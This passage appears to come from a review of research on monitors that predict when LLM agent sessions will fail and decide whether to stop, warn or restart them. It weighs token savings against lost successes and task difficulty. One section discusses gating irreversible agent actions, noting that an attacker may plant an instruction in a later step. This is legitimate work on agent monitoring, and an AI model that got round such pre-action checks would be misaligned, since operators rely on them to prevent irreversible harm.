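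Failure rates matter for milder interventions too. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a monitor that either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail. If the intervention rescues a share r of the sessions that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded, it raises the success rate only if the failure rate exceeds

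d / (r + d).

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, intervening rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), so it could help only if the failure rate exceeded 82%. The actual rate was 89%, and in the full test the best version of the intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. On HotpotQA, where the three agents answered 57–70% of questions correctly on their own, no version helped. The accuracy of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the version that did best. The monitor had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, so a poor ranking of runs by risk of failure doesn't explain the damage.

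### Which error to limit

When the risk is wasted computing, the operator should limit false alarms. A missed failure wastes at most the rest of the session's budget, which a spending cap already limits, while a false alarm destroys work that may be worth far more. This is why most of these tests take as their null hypothesis that the session is healthy.

The comparison flips when the agent might take an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a database. If the harm would be a loss of 10,000 and a success is worth 100, the operator should intervene once the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, the policy still breaks even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

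Here the operator should limit missed failures, and can do so by swapping the hypotheses. The null is now that the session is harmful, and rejecting it means allowing the risky action. The evidence is the inverted likelihood ratio, healthy over harmful. With the verifier that flags 10% of steps in healthy sessions and 30% in harmful ones, a clean step multiplies this evidence by 9/7 and a flag divides it by 3. If the agent may act only after the evidence reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever clearing a harmful session to 5%. Starting from 1, the evidence reaches 20 after twelve clean steps in a row.

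The swapped test delays healthy sessions by about 26 steps on average, ignoring overshoot, and does not limit how many of them wait too long. When evidence is lacking, the agent also has to pause or ask a person, whereas under the usual null it carries on.

Clean earlier steps are little evidence that an attacker hasn't planted an instruction in the next one, so the operator needs a fresh check just before each irreversible action. If the operator sets the check's threshold from past sessions, limiting missed failures to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmful examples, and most operators will have far fewer real incidents than that.

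### Asking the agent whether to give up

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognise when their own sessions are hopeless. They recorded complete sessions by five leading models in four environments: box-pushing puzzles, search questions, bug fixes and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each session and asked the same model at every turn how much more budget it needed, or whether the task had become impossible.

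Stopping at the first "impossible" saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed sessions and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved in failed sessions | Failed sessions stopped | Wrong "impossible" answers, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
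| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column counts turns in successful sessions, so it doesn't show what share of those sessions the rule would stop. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a 4.2-point drop in success rate means losing 8.4% of its successes. If failed sessions use half of all tokens, the savings fall to 14–32% of the total, before subtracting the tokens used to ask the extra question at every turn.

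The savings were largest in the warehouse and on the bug fixes, and close to zero on the search questions, where sessions were short. The researchers made half of the warehouse targets unreachable, which few real workloads would match.

Most models also recognised failure late. After using 60% of the budget in a failed session, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Large savings are still possible because a single answer of "impossible" ends the session. Asking the model at every turn makes at least one such answer more likely, including in sessions that would have succeeded.

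### What a lost success is worth

*StopLoss* uses a small separate monitor and counts its costs. The monitor reads the three most recent actions and results at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. If stopping avoids a share g of the running costs, monitoring adds a share m, and the rule loses a share r of the successes, the cost per remaining success changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

Stopping lowers this cost only if g exceeds m + r.

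The rule values a lost success at the average cost of producing one. This suits an operator with an endless supply of similar tasks, who can replace a lost success at that cost, but not a developer who needs one particular bug fixed. More generally, stopping is worthwhile if a success is worth less than (g − m)/r times its average cost. The table applies this condition to two agents' results on the bug-fixing benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

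| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per success | Successes lost | Net spending saved | Stopping pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 3 of 306 | 5% | 5.5 times its average cost |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0 of 326 | none | never pays |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 40 of 144 | 45% | 1.6 times |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 9 of 107 | 36% | 4.3 times |

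Running all 425 Verified tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44. The monitor saved about $1.55 but lost three correct fixes, so stopping early was worthwhile only if a fix was worth less than about 52 cents. The same break-even value is about 2.5 times the average cost for LeBet and about 1.1 times for E-valuator on MATH. Stopping early can therefore reduce the cost per success and still be a bad trade for anyone who cares about the individual task.

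The third row also shows a threshold failing on new data. The target was to stop 5% of successful sessions, but the monitor stopped 27.8%. Successful sessions were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13 on Verified, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The scores of healthy sessions may also have shifted.

A more accurate monitor can still lose money if each check is expensive. Claude Opus 5 ranked failing sessions more accurately than any other monitor in the study when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified. Stopping sessions based on its judgments avoided 16.0% of the running costs, but the checks added 44.9%, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of GPT-5.6 Luna, the checks alone cost $33.20, more than running every task to the end.

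### A trigger with an adjustable preference

Operators place different values on speed and accuracy. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, built a learned trigger, α-STOP, that lets them choose the balance without retraining. Its α is a preference between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the false-alarm limit. The trigger learns to maximise

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay),

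so a higher α generally leads to later, more accurate alarms.

Baidya and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of conversations and two sets of agent sessions. They summarise each method by the area its settings cover on a chart of accuracy against speed. The area for α-STOP was 3–42% larger than for the better of two established learned triggers. It was 1–14% larger than for a plain threshold on the same failure predictions, which means that much of the benefit was available without a learned trigger.

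Baidya and colleagues report how much cheaper their monitor is than repeated calls to GPT-5.2, but not how many agent tokens its alarms would save, and they warn that better alarms don't guarantee net savings. Their training objective also weights both kinds of wrong prediction equally. In the example above, a false alarm costs 80 and a missed failure costs 20, so an operator with those costs would want a trigger that raises alarms less readily.

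Evidence of failure tends to come late, which further limits the savings. Three language models rated the turns of failed sessions in hindsight and marked only 5–11% as highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first such turn came 59–84% of the way through the session. An alarm that could not fire before that turn would save at most 16–41% of the turns.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A monitor can predict failure well just by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example from two bugs in the web framework Django. The same agent fixed one bug in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first bug and 90% to every attempt at the second, without reading any of them. Its AUC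 is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 among attempts at the same bug, because those all have the same score.

The usual AUC pools all the sessions and combines the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC,

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both sessions come from the same agent and task. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%. A pooled AUC therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

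Within tasks, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same in mathematics, where a probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning had a pooled AUC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUC of 0.496. The abort cascade's strong first-round scores may also partly reflect task difficulty, since its data contained several attempts at each task.

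If the operator won't retry the task, difficulty is a good reason to stop. A 10% chance of success is too low in the example above, whether the task is hard or the attempt has gone wrong. But the operator could often have recognised a hard task before starting. In a replay of 500 tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by another model's past success rates and their average token use, compared with 53 when they were taken in turn. For new tasks, the operator would have to estimate both figures.

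Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added simulated monitors of varying quality to this kind of task selection. Stopping after five turns solved more tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a 10-million-token budget, or 0.93 with 5 million. On another collection, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. With a tight budget and good task selection, the agent probably attempts few tasks that it will fail, so a monitor can save few tokens.

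### Restarts under a shared budget

The strongest evidence against early restarts comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who studied 147,002 recorded coding sessions from four combinations of model and agent program. At 20,000 tokens, nearly all sessions were still running, and in the largest collection, 88% had run a test and 33% had edited code. Yet neither counts of the agent's actions nor a small language model trained on pairs of attempts at the same task could separate successes from failures within a task. The language model's AUC was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.51.

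The researchers next replayed restarts. A learned rule stopped the lower-scoring half of the active sessions at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, which had to fit into the remaining budget. A second rule stopped the same number at random. With a shared budget of 75,000 tokens, the success rates were:

| Agent program and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
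|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.15% | 41.53% | 41.99% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.71% | 20.66% | 18.68% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.19% | 20.16% | 19.39% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.05% | 35.76% | 36.42% |

It seems odd that a score with no ability to rank attempts beats random stopping in two rows. Srinivasan and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference into two parts. Let v_i be the change in the chance of success from restarting session i, and D_i the difference between the two rules' probabilities of stopping it. The learned rule's advantage is then exactly

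Σ_t (n_t/N) D̄_t v̄_t + (1/N) Σ_t Σ_i (D_i − D̄_t)(v_i − v̄_t),

where n_t is the number of active sessions on task t, N is the number of all sessions, and bars mark averages over a task's active sessions. The first term is the gain from choosing which tasks to stop. The second is the gain from choosing the right attempts within a task.

Suppose ten sessions are working on an easy task and ten on a hard one. Stopping and restarting a session lowers its chance of success from 80% to 50% on the easy task and from 10% to 5% on the hard one. Stopping five sessions of each at random loses 5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.75 successes on average. Stopping all ten sessions on the hard task loses only 0.5, because each restart lowers the chance of success less there. Letting every session continue would lose none.

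The real data followed this pattern. For SWE-agent, the learned rule's advantage was 1.98 percentage points, of which 1.75 came from the choice of tasks and 0.24 from the choice of attempts (figures are rounded). Across the four settings, the choice of attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

Continuing was better in 216 of 224 configurations, which combined four settings, four budgets, seven thresholds and the two restart rules. Better means more successes without using more tokens, or fewer tokens without losing successes. Seven of the other eight configurations were ties, and the last gained 0.0033 percentage points of success for 376 extra tokens per session. Half of the configurations used budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which were too small for most replacements to finish. With the larger budgets, which provide a fairer test, continuing was better in 111 of 112 configurations.

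### Restarts that keep the earlier work

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports a clear gain from restarting, under different conditions. The new agent gets a fresh budget and doesn't see the old conversation. It receives the stopped session's code edits as an unverified patch that it can inspect, apply or discard.

With Qwen3.6-27B and a 25% false-alarm target, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 sessions, including 80 that would have succeeded. Restarting with the edits kept raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while a cold restart, which discards them, raised it only to 66.8%.

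| | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sessions rescued | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Healthy sessions lost | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Net change in successes | +1 | +26 |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The results for cold restarts match the findings of Srinivasan and colleagues. Of the 194 stopped sessions, 41% would have succeeded if left alone, compared with 83% of the sessions that were not stopped, so the alarms did help predict failure. But only 42% of the cold restarts succeeded, almost the same share as if the stopped sessions had continued. The restarts solved 73% of the tasks on which the alarm was false and 20% of those on which it was correct. Apparently the alarms tended to occur on harder tasks, which were also hard for a new attempt.

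Keeping the edits raised the replacements' success rate to 55%. Most of the advantage over a cold restart came from healthy sessions, because an agent that inherits a nearly correct patch can often finish it. False alarms therefore do much less harm, and the operator can tolerate more of them.

The controller waited for the stopped agent to finish its current round of edits, which used more tokens than stopping it immediately. Stopping immediately lost 19% of the healthy sessions, compared with 9% with the wait and 28% with a cold restart, so the edits seem to help even without the extra steps. The study doesn't show whether using 43.8% more tokens in another way, such as for a second independent attempt at selected tasks, would have achieved as much. The 500 sessions also covered only 100 tasks, so a few tasks could account for much of the improvement.

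### Later evidence and weaker agents

Differences between attempts do emerge in longer sessions. In Srinivasan and colleagues' largest collection, the within-task AUC rose from about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens to 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. But only 23% of sessions were still running at 60,000 tokens, and a replacement that shared the original attempt's budget would have had little of it left. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* allows no alarms in the first 20 steps and gives the replacement a fresh budget, so it can wait for better evidence.

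Its monitor also learned from intermediate test results. During training, the researchers tested the agent's code after each edit and taught the monitor to estimate how many of the required tests the code would pass. Srinivasan and colleagues adapted the same small model but left out these results and checked each session only once, so their near-chance result doesn't rule out that test progress is a useful signal. The cold-restart figures suggest that the monitor trained on test results still relied heavily on task difficulty, at least for Qwen3.6-27B.

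Weaker agents fail in more recognisable ways. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUC fell with capability, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may be why cold restarts at a 10% false-alarm target added 2.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.6 for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. Models of different strength also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

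Some sessions fail only because they run out of budget. Bulut had two small models attempt mathematics problems from scratch under increasing token limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%. Ministral-3 would solve many of the problems it failed if it had more tokens, so stopping it early would be a mistake. Continuing or restarting Gemma-4 within that range would not help much.

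Bulut also compared continuing with restarting at the same total number of tokens, and continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons. The comparisons covered only partial solutions from which Ministral-3 had already succeeded in most repeated continuations. They show that promising work is worth continuing, but an operator deciding whether to stop usually doesn't know whether the work is promising.
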